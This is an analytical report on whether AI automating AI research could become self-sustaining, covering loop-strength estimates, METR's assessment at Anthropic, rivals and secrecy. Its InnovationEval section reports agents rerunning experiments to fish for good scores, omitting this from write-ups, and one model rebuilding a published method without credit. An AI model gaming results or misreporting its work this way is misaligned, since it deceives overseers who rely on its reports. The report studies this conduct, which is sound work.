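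The danger could also begin before full automation. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over the last task, yet progress can speed up without limit as the human share shrinks. Regulators who waited for a company to announce that its research was fully automated might find the acceleration already well under way.

When a regulator starts preparing could matter more than the exact value of r. A regulator that needed 12 months and started in August 2026, when Anthropic's figure reached 26%, would be ready about a year before the mid-2028 date. If it started at full automation, it would face a 41% chance, by Forethought's estimates, of three years' worth of progress happening within a four-month period.

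## Is the loop strong enough today to sustain itself?

Most of those forecasts start at full automation, which no company has reached, but the loop already runs in part. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that it was too weak to sustain itself. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Both findings can be true, because a loop can speed up research a great deal without being strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

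### A test with three numbers

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product:

loop strength = return to research × AI's effect on research × algorithms' effect on AI

The loop sustains itself if the result is above 1. The return to research, called r in the forecasts above, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have all roughly tripled each year.

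For the other two numbers, Cunningham and colleagues measure model capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, as doubling training compute did for past models. The formula expresses this as 6.5, the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

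AI's effect on research is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. With the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, the loop sustains itself only if this effect is at least about 0.15, or 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet that threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

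Nobody has run that comparison, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the past. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a time when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so

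1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles while staff and chips stay fixed. Models gain 4.5 points, which raises research effort by about half. With a return to research of 1, effort would have to double to keep the pace steady, so progress slows. If each point were worth 15% more effort, effort would double and the pace would hold.

### How much of this is guesswork

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on AI's effect on research. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and use it to show that even a generous estimate falls short of the threshold. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR had also found in previous research that people have trouble answering such questions accurately.

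Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. But AI systems can easily write more lines than a person would need, so the true gain may be smaller. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

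Research effort also grows by less than staff productivity does. If staff and experiment compute matter equally, making staff four times as productive only doubles research effort.

The return to research is uncertain too. The estimate that efficiency triples each year dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining. Anson Ho later estimated a tenfold yearly gain for all AI software, while Gundlach and colleagues found a yearly gain of about 1.5-fold for models trained at small scale. The table shows the strength of the loop for these rates and for different gains in research effort over the 16 points, with the other inputs held fixed.

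| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort up 1.4 times | Up 2 times | Up 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 times | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Only one of the nine combinations passes the test, and it uses the highest rate of progress and a survey answer that is probably exaggerated. The top row may be the most relevant to a company with a fixed stock of chips, because the company could not keep making its training runs larger. The loop is probably below the threshold on present evidence, but the margin could be small or very large.

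The loop is probably also getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

An average over 16 points can hide such a change. In an invented example, research effort doubles over the first 12 points and doubles again over the last four. The average is still 9% a point, but each of the last four points adds 19%, which is enough to pass. The effect could also weaken. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems working on their own may quickly use up the easy improvements.

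### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

Futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam, known for his early forecasts of cheap solar power and batteries, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be about 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. This implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 today, where 1 is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.6 would have to rise only about 1.7-fold.

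Naam draws on the same model, so the difference most likely comes from his inputs. A lower estimate of how much AI helps researchers could produce his range. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If research effort had risen by that much over the 16 points, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger to sustain itself. If chips account for half of research effort, the shortfall doubles.

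Cunningham and colleagues show that AI's effect on research can also be estimated from spending. The estimate is the value of one index point, compared with running more AI researchers, multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running them. Older estimates put the value of a point at 0.15 to 0.3, meaning it is worth roughly 16–35% more AI researchers. If a company spent 10% of its research budget on running them, AI's effect on research would be 1.5–3% a point, and the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam says.

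The 10% figure is invented, because no company publishes the real share. If the share were 50%, the same method would give 7.5–15% per point, and the top of that range is almost enough to sustain the loop. The spending estimate will therefore probably rise as companies shift their budgets towards AI labour, which OpenAI has begun to do.

The two positions are closer than they look from the headline numbers. Cunningham and colleagues used assumptions that favored the loop and still found it too weak to sustain itself, while Naam's range fits more cautious assumptions. Both positions depend on an effect that nobody has measured well.

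Naam also argues more broadly against a runaway. He says that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive numbers, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. His most useful point is that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing, which is what a loop below the threshold would look like. Heavy use of AI in research is therefore not by itself a sign of a runaway. He still expects very fast progress and accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR published evidence of acceleration less than six weeks after he argued that there were no signs of it.

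### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also reports that Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR still could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

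METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate, made before recent internal models were added, was about 1.7.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the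 true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's comparison period already includes many reasoning models, so they are unlikely to explain all of the newer acceleration.

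The public can't check the 80% because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold research back. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't see how METR reached that conclusion.

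METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities work. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

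Anthropic's public risk report in August was more reassuring than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. It considered a figure above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

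METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The faster pace began in October 2025, so the public received an independent estimate of it about a year late, even though Anthropic had cooperated.

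### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of Anthropic's researchers, because their work is only one source of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

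The other source of progress is growth in training compute. If algorithms and compute each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

Cotra estimates how much more productive labour must become to speed up algorithmic progress, using a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights on labour and experiment compute. The pace of progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.

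That would be enough only at the start. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, AI is making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the roughly twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff informally report. She compares the tenfold gain to a researcher getting ten working days for every calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many colleagues.

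The calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table uses the values METR obtained with different methods, and its results depend on the assumptions that algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour productivity needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
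| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

If AI caused only 80% of an acceleration to 1.9 times the earlier pace, the labour figure falls from 7.8 to about 6. The figure for all developers, 1.4, implies only a threefold gain. A tenfold gain is therefore a reasonable estimate if METR's main result is right, but the public data also fit a much smaller gain.

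Cotra's formula also sets no compute ceiling. If rho is about −0.4, the manufacturing value, and labour and compute have equal weights, a 2.8-fold pace would require a 17-fold gain in labour. If compute has a two-thirds weight, no gain in labour could push the pace above 2.8-fold. So if METR is right and Anthropic's experiment compute did not grow unusually fast, the compute limit is probably weaker than the most pessimistic estimates imply.

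Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers further and the researchers building better models sooner. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, but also regards METR's assessment as the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

Her tenfold estimate does not show that the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating, which the extrapolation requires. If labour and compute matter equally, a tenfold gain in labour raises research effort about 3.2-fold. Over the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues use, that averages about 7% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.5. Anthropic's newest internal models probably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points and lower the average. Her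 forecast could be right only if the latest improvements in AI help researchers much more than the average improvement has.

### What agents do when left alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tested whether agents could do a whole research project without help. Agents had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

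The test began with two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and removed improvements that broke the task's rules, only 15% remained. Sol also seemed to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

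Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. A company using such agents would need people to check their work, which would reduce the speed-up.

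Newer models did better but did not match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra, which was probably trained on the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

These results are good evidence against full automation but weak evidence against METR's finding. The test used one task and compared the agents with a method that had already succeeded. Many human researchers given the same task and budget would probably fall short of that method too. More importantly, the agents at Anthropic work with researchers who choose the problems, notice when a result looks wrong, and give the agents the parts of a project that agents do well. METR likewise found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant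 contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported early signs that this might change.

The experiment makes Cotra's extrapolation harder to accept. People may still be needed to choose directions and detect false results, which would limit the pace. But Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have, so this obstacle could shrink quickly.

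### How a weak loop can double the pace

Cunningham and colleagues' test is about what would happen if staff and chips stopped growing, but Anthropic's are still growing. Its compute commitments grew about fivefold in the first half of 2026. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still amplify the progress that comes from such growth.

Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would bring 100 units of progress a year, and the loop strength is 0.5. Those 100 units make AI useful enough to add another 50. The 50 add 25, the 25 add 12.5, and so on, for a total of 200. AI has doubled the pace, but each round of feedback is smaller than the one before. In general, a constant loop strength of s eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s), if the outside inputs keep growing at the same rate and the return to research is 1.

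| Loop strength | Eventual pace, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR's main estimate of 1.9 corresponds to a loop strength of just under 0.5, and its figure for all developers corresponds to about 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues' rough result of 0.6 is similar. Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 would produce a pace at most 1.25 times the old one, which is hard to reconcile with METR's main estimate but not with its lowest values.

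If the loop has a strength of 0.5 and Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips, its progress would gradually slow. Acceleration of this kind depends on growth that outsiders can partly observe, such as hiring and new data centres. But a loop below the threshold isn't necessarily safe. The table shows that at a strength of 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast for as long as the inputs kept growing.

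The feedback also takes time, since a company has to train a better model and its researchers have to learn to use it. A doubled pace may therefore be where a loop with a strength of 0.5 levels off, or an early stage of a stronger loop. METR's estimate covers a single year, which is too short to distinguish the two.

Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include a second loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. The two loops together could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone, but only if the developer kept buying chips.

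### Telling a boost from a runaway

Further measurements of the pace would help most. If the loop is below the threshold and its strength stays the same, the pace of Anthropic's progress should level off at roughly its new speed, as long as staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates. If the loop is above the threshold, the next measurements should show progress three times as fast as before, then four times, without a matching surge in staff or compute. A rising pace would not prove that the loop is above the threshold, because a loop of 0.6 that was gaining strength would also produce one. But it would be hard to explain with a loop as weak as Naam's.

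However, such measurements are becoming less reliable. METR noted that models are close to the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. This leaves little room to show improvement, so progress could seem to level off when it has not. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found later in November that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Harder tests of open-ended research could help, such as InnovationEval, which Epoch AI plans to expand.

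A developer could also measure AI's effect on research directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials of how much researchers gain from a more capable model. For example, a company could give a new model to half its teams, keep every team's staff and experiment compute the same, and compare their progress over the following months. If the new model scored three points higher and the loop was at the threshold, the teams using it would make about 50–60% more progress from the same resources. At 9% a point, they would make about 30% more. Research results are noisy, so the company would need many teams to detect the difference, and a short trial would miss gains that took longer to appear.

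Spending data would be easier to collect. The share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers would replace the invented 10% in the calculation above, and figures for staff and experiment compute would show how much of the faster pace came from ordinary growth. Data on algorithmic efficiency growth would replace the 2024 estimate. Anthropic already has estimates of its algorithmic progress, which it showed to METR and then removed from the published assessment.

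## Would rivals close behind keep one developer from racing ahead unseen?

Anthropic could withhold its estimates from the public, but it could not stop OpenAI and Google from building similar systems. Close competition might reassure governments because competitors might detect an acceleration at another company, and might limit that company's advantage by copying it or by reaching the same point themselves. Either could happen without the other, since a competitor might detect an acceleration it could not match, or match one without learning that it had been behind.

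### How knowledge passes between developers

The leading developers train similar models on similar chips, and their researchers read many of the same papers, so they sometimes make the same discovery independently. This does more to limit a developer's advantage than to expose it, because a company that finds a better training method doesn't learn whether a competitor has already been using it for six months.

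Published methods let rivals copy what worked without paying for the experiments that failed. Papers also show what a developer knew when it published them. But a developer whose progress was accelerating could stop publishing, and rivals might not notice, since companies already publish so little about post-training.

Hiring is harder for a company to control. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, which draws on interviews from 2025, mentions reported signing bonuses of $100 million at Meta and a safety researcher's move from OpenAI to Anthropic. A recruit from a rival knows which of its experiments failed and how good its unreleased models were. In an acceleration, that knowledge would quickly go out of date. If the rival were moving at ten times its former pace, a recruit who left a month ago would have missed ten months of progress at the old pace.

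Rivals probably gain the most from released products. They can test a new model on the day it comes out, train their own models on its answers (distillation), or use it in their research. Whitfill, who co-wrote the estimates of sigma discussed earlier, imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop the models in between. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically, and answers that developers are more likely to use their best models internally.

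In 2025 most of the researchers whom Transformer interviewed thought that companies' internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, argued that companies had to show their best work because their valuations depended on investors believing in their technical edge. Davidson replied that this might change once internal models did most of the research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report suggesting that the change may be near, but because of safety concerns. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their most capable models are safe to release, and both companies have debated keeping future ones for internal use only. If they did so, competitors would lose their best means of detecting an acceleration and catching up with it.

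### How close the leaders are

By public measures, the leading developers are weeks or a few months apart. In October 2026, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 on its capabilities index, the ECI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Earlier in the year, a gap of eight points corresponded to about four months of progress. At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind in October, and Fable 5.2 was about ten weeks ahead of October's best models.

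These gaps are small compared with the errors in measuring them. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, at 158, with an interval from 155 to 166. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156 and 157, both inside that interval.

Which model ranks first also depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra was ahead overall but scored three points lower than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Software engineering probably matters more than mathematics for automating AI research, so the overall score could hide a lead in the area that matters most. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (26 November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering.

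Behind the leaders are the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The table shows how far the best of these trailed the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Measure | Date of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
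| Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General capability, best Chinese model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General capability, best American model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Such figures depend on the date chosen. The Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag will grow until someone releases a better open model. The choice of test matters even more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It also warns that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the outside services that run open models for the testers can make the models perform worse.

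These lags are all between released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader holds its models back for four months and a follower holds its own back for one, the true lead is three months longer than the public one. An observer who sees only release dates cannot tell whether the follower is close behind or the leader is delaying its releases.

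### The same result on the same day

In autumn 2026 the public got a rare look at what unreleased models could do. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery to 16 October. Both companies used internal models, according to *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

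Two matches within a month are good evidence that neither company was far ahead in this kind of mathematics. A company with a year's lead would probably have had the results long before its competitor. But the evidence is weakened because the dates may not show when each company could first have produced its results. Anthropic had its core algorithm for ten days before announcing it, and a company that hears of a competitor's plans can hurry its own announcement. A model might also have been able to solve the problem months before anyone tried it. And the software engineering scores suggest that parity in mathematics does not imply parity in AI research.

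The announcements also gave each company information about the other's unreleased models that it could not have got from a product. Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only for problems with more than 10^10,000 variables, so nobody could sell it. Competition for prestige probably encouraged both companies to publish. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI #192* that Google likewise announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a benchmark index, before outsiders could use it. Rivalry can therefore lead developers to reveal how capable their models are, but it gives them no similar reason to reveal how they built them.

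### How a lead of three months becomes thirty

The best reply to the claim that close rivals would limit an advantage is a simple calculation. Suppose that a leader is d months ahead when it reaches the level of capability at which AI can greatly speed up research. It then moves s times as fast as before. The follower keeps its old pace until it reaches the same level d months later. By then, the leader has moved ahead by

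gap = s × d

months of progress at the old pace. With a lead of three months and a tenfold speed-up, the gap is thirty months. Chan and colleagues warn that an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones in this way.

The table applies the formula to leads like those measured in 2026. The middle column uses the compute ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace, calculated earlier for a rho of −0.4.

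| Lead at the start | Pace doubles | Pace rises 5.7 times | Pace rises 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 34 months | 60 months |

If one developer's progress doubles in speed, roughly what METR found at Anthropic, close rivals still limit its advantage. But at ten times the usual speed, even a six-week lead grows to more than a year of ordinary progress.

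All the leading developers already use AI in their research, but the formula assumes that the follower gains nothing from AI until it reaches the leader's starting point. If the follower were already working twice as fast because of AI, it would close the three-month distance in a month and a half, and the gap would be 15 months instead of 30.

Copying would help too. If the follower learned the leader's method after k months and could use it at once, the gap would be

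gap = d + (s − 1) × k

If the leader had the same three-month lead and tenfold pace, and the follower copied its method after one month, the gap would stop growing at 12 months. Each further month of secrecy would add nine months. But the follower's model might not be good enough to use the method, in which case the follower would first have to catch up or steal the leader's model. Mowshowitz reports that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its workplace messaging system, through weaknesses in other companies' software. Messages could reveal methods, but stealing a model would probably be harder.

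Even a follower with the right method might lack the money to use it. RAND, a research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* simulated 4,000 combinations of assumptions, and between 40% and 60% of them led to a hundredfold gap in income that was still widening. These percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities. In one route to such a gap, the leader could pull away even when technology spread fairly freely, because its extra income paid for infrastructure faster than rivals could respond. That route requires a lot of construction, which outsiders could see.

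### When a ceiling lets the follower catch up

An early limit on capability would shrink the gap again. Suppose the leader and the follower can each get only 20 months' worth of progress past the level at which the leader sped up. The table shows the gap between them, in months of progress at the old pace, for a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up.

| Months since the leader sped up | No ceiling | Ceiling at 20 months of progress |
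|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 |

The leader reaches the ceiling after two months and stays there while the follower catches up. A compute limit on the pace of research would instead lower s, which would make the gap smaller but not close it as long as both companies kept advancing.

The ceiling on software progress would have to come early to keep the gap small. The Forethought simulation put it 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of progress. At ten times that pace, the leader would need at least seven months to reach it, and a follower three months behind would face the full 30-month gap before then. A gradual slowdown is more likely to help. If both companies slowed to five times the recent pace, a three-month lead would be worth 15 months of progress.

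Rivals would also need similar resources to reach the same ceiling. If the size of training runs sets the limit, as in the extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues, a follower with half the leader's training compute would stop at a quarter of the leader's capability.

A narrowing gap in test scores could also be misleading. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues compare developers whose compute grows at different rates in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). They prove that on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap eventually disappears. On a measure without a maximum, the gap generally disappears only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

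They give the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. Once the agent usually makes none, a more expensive model hardly helps. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible and keeps benefiting from better models. If AI progress accelerated, a follower could match the leader on every standard test and still be far behind on the long research projects that keep the leader ahead.

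### Reasons to hide and reasons to hurry

Rivalry also makes secrecy more valuable, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show. A competitor a few weeks behind could use the removed information immediately, while a distant one could do little with it. Close rivals are supposed to help expose an acceleration, but they also give a developer a stronger reason to withhold the evidence for it. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, so a developer can let an outsider report that it has sped up without showing competitors how.

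Close rivals also make it harder for the leader to slow down. Suppose the leader has built up its thirty-month gap and then stops to check whether its models are safe. A follower moving at ten times the old pace covers those thirty months of progress in three. However large the gap in capability becomes, the leader can pause for no more than the original three months before the follower catches up. The leader may not know how much time it has, because its rivals hide their progress too, and fear of being overtaken would push it to assume it has less.

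Concern about the danger may not overcome this pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic doubled its pace even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower growth in capabilities. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare international agreements that would let developers pace their progress "without fear of falling behind".

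### What a rival would do with the knowledge

A competitor that detected an acceleration might tell nobody. If it expected to catch up, it would gain more by copying the leader than by drawing regulators' attention to work it also wanted to do. A competitor that no longer expected to catch up would have more reason to raise the alarm, but officials might dismiss its warning as an attempt to slow the leader down. The competitor would also have trouble proving its case if its evidence came from recruits who had promised the leader confidentiality.

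Several developers accelerating together would be easier to notice than one. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance each month (an invented figure) of detecting an acceleration at one company. With three companies, the monthly chance of detecting at least one rises to 49% if the chances are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since all three might hide the same kinds of evidence, but three companies still have more staff, suppliers and products than one.

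Restraining several companies would be harder. If a government stopped only one, it would let the others take the lead, and some of those might be abroad. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. If American developers stopped releasing better models, the best Chinese open-weight developer would match their public models in about three months at its present pace, based on Raschka's figures. It might take longer if that developer relies on learning from new American models.

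## Could a company with thousands of staff keep it secret?

A rival that detected an acceleration might keep quiet for commercial reasons, but employees have other motives. Some might reveal it because they feared what they were building, and others might tell friends. One employee is enough to give the secret away, and each of America's leading AI companies has thousands, as *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* notes.

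### How the chances add up

Suppose that n people know about the acceleration, and that each has the same chance, p, of disclosing it in any given month. One person stays silent for a month with probability 1 − p. If everyone decides independently, all n people stay silent for t months with probability (1 − p)^(nt), so

chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

The table shows the result for a few invented values of p.

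| Chance that one person talks in a month | 20 people, 4 months | 20 people, 12 months | 2,000 people, 4 months | 2,000 people, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 2% | 55% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 21% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 91% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An employee with a 0.1% chance of disclosing the secret each month would keep it for more than 80 years on average. Among 2,000 such employees, someone would almost certainly disclose it within four months, while a group of 20 would probably keep it for a year. A faster acceleration is also easier to hide. If 2,000 people know and each has a 0.01% monthly chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 91% over twelve months but only 55% over four.

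Colleagues don't decide independently, though. They have the same managers and confidentiality agreements, often own shares in the company, and hear the same arguments for staying quiet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the staff are so loyal that nobody ever talks, and otherwise each person has a p of 0.2%. The average p is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 2,000 people talks within a year falls from almost 100% to 50%, and adding more staff would not raise it. For 20 people, the chance only falls from 21% to 19%. The formula is therefore least reliable for large workforces, even though it gives them the highest chance of a leak.

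It also treats everyone as equally well informed. An engineer may know that her own team is working much faster without knowing whether the whole company is.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed well over 100,000 people. If they had all known its purpose, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it in any given month, the chance of disclosure within three years would have been 97%. Most of them did not know, so the calculation should use a much smaller number of people. But some of those who did know told Soviet intelligence.

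*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what the Manhattan Project might teach AI policymakers, reports that Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first nuclear test in 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies' help.

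The American public and most of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project until the United States dropped the first bomb on Japan. Harry Truman asked about one of the project's plants in 1943, as a senator investigating military spending, but the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman later spent almost three months as vice-president without learning what the project was for, and got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

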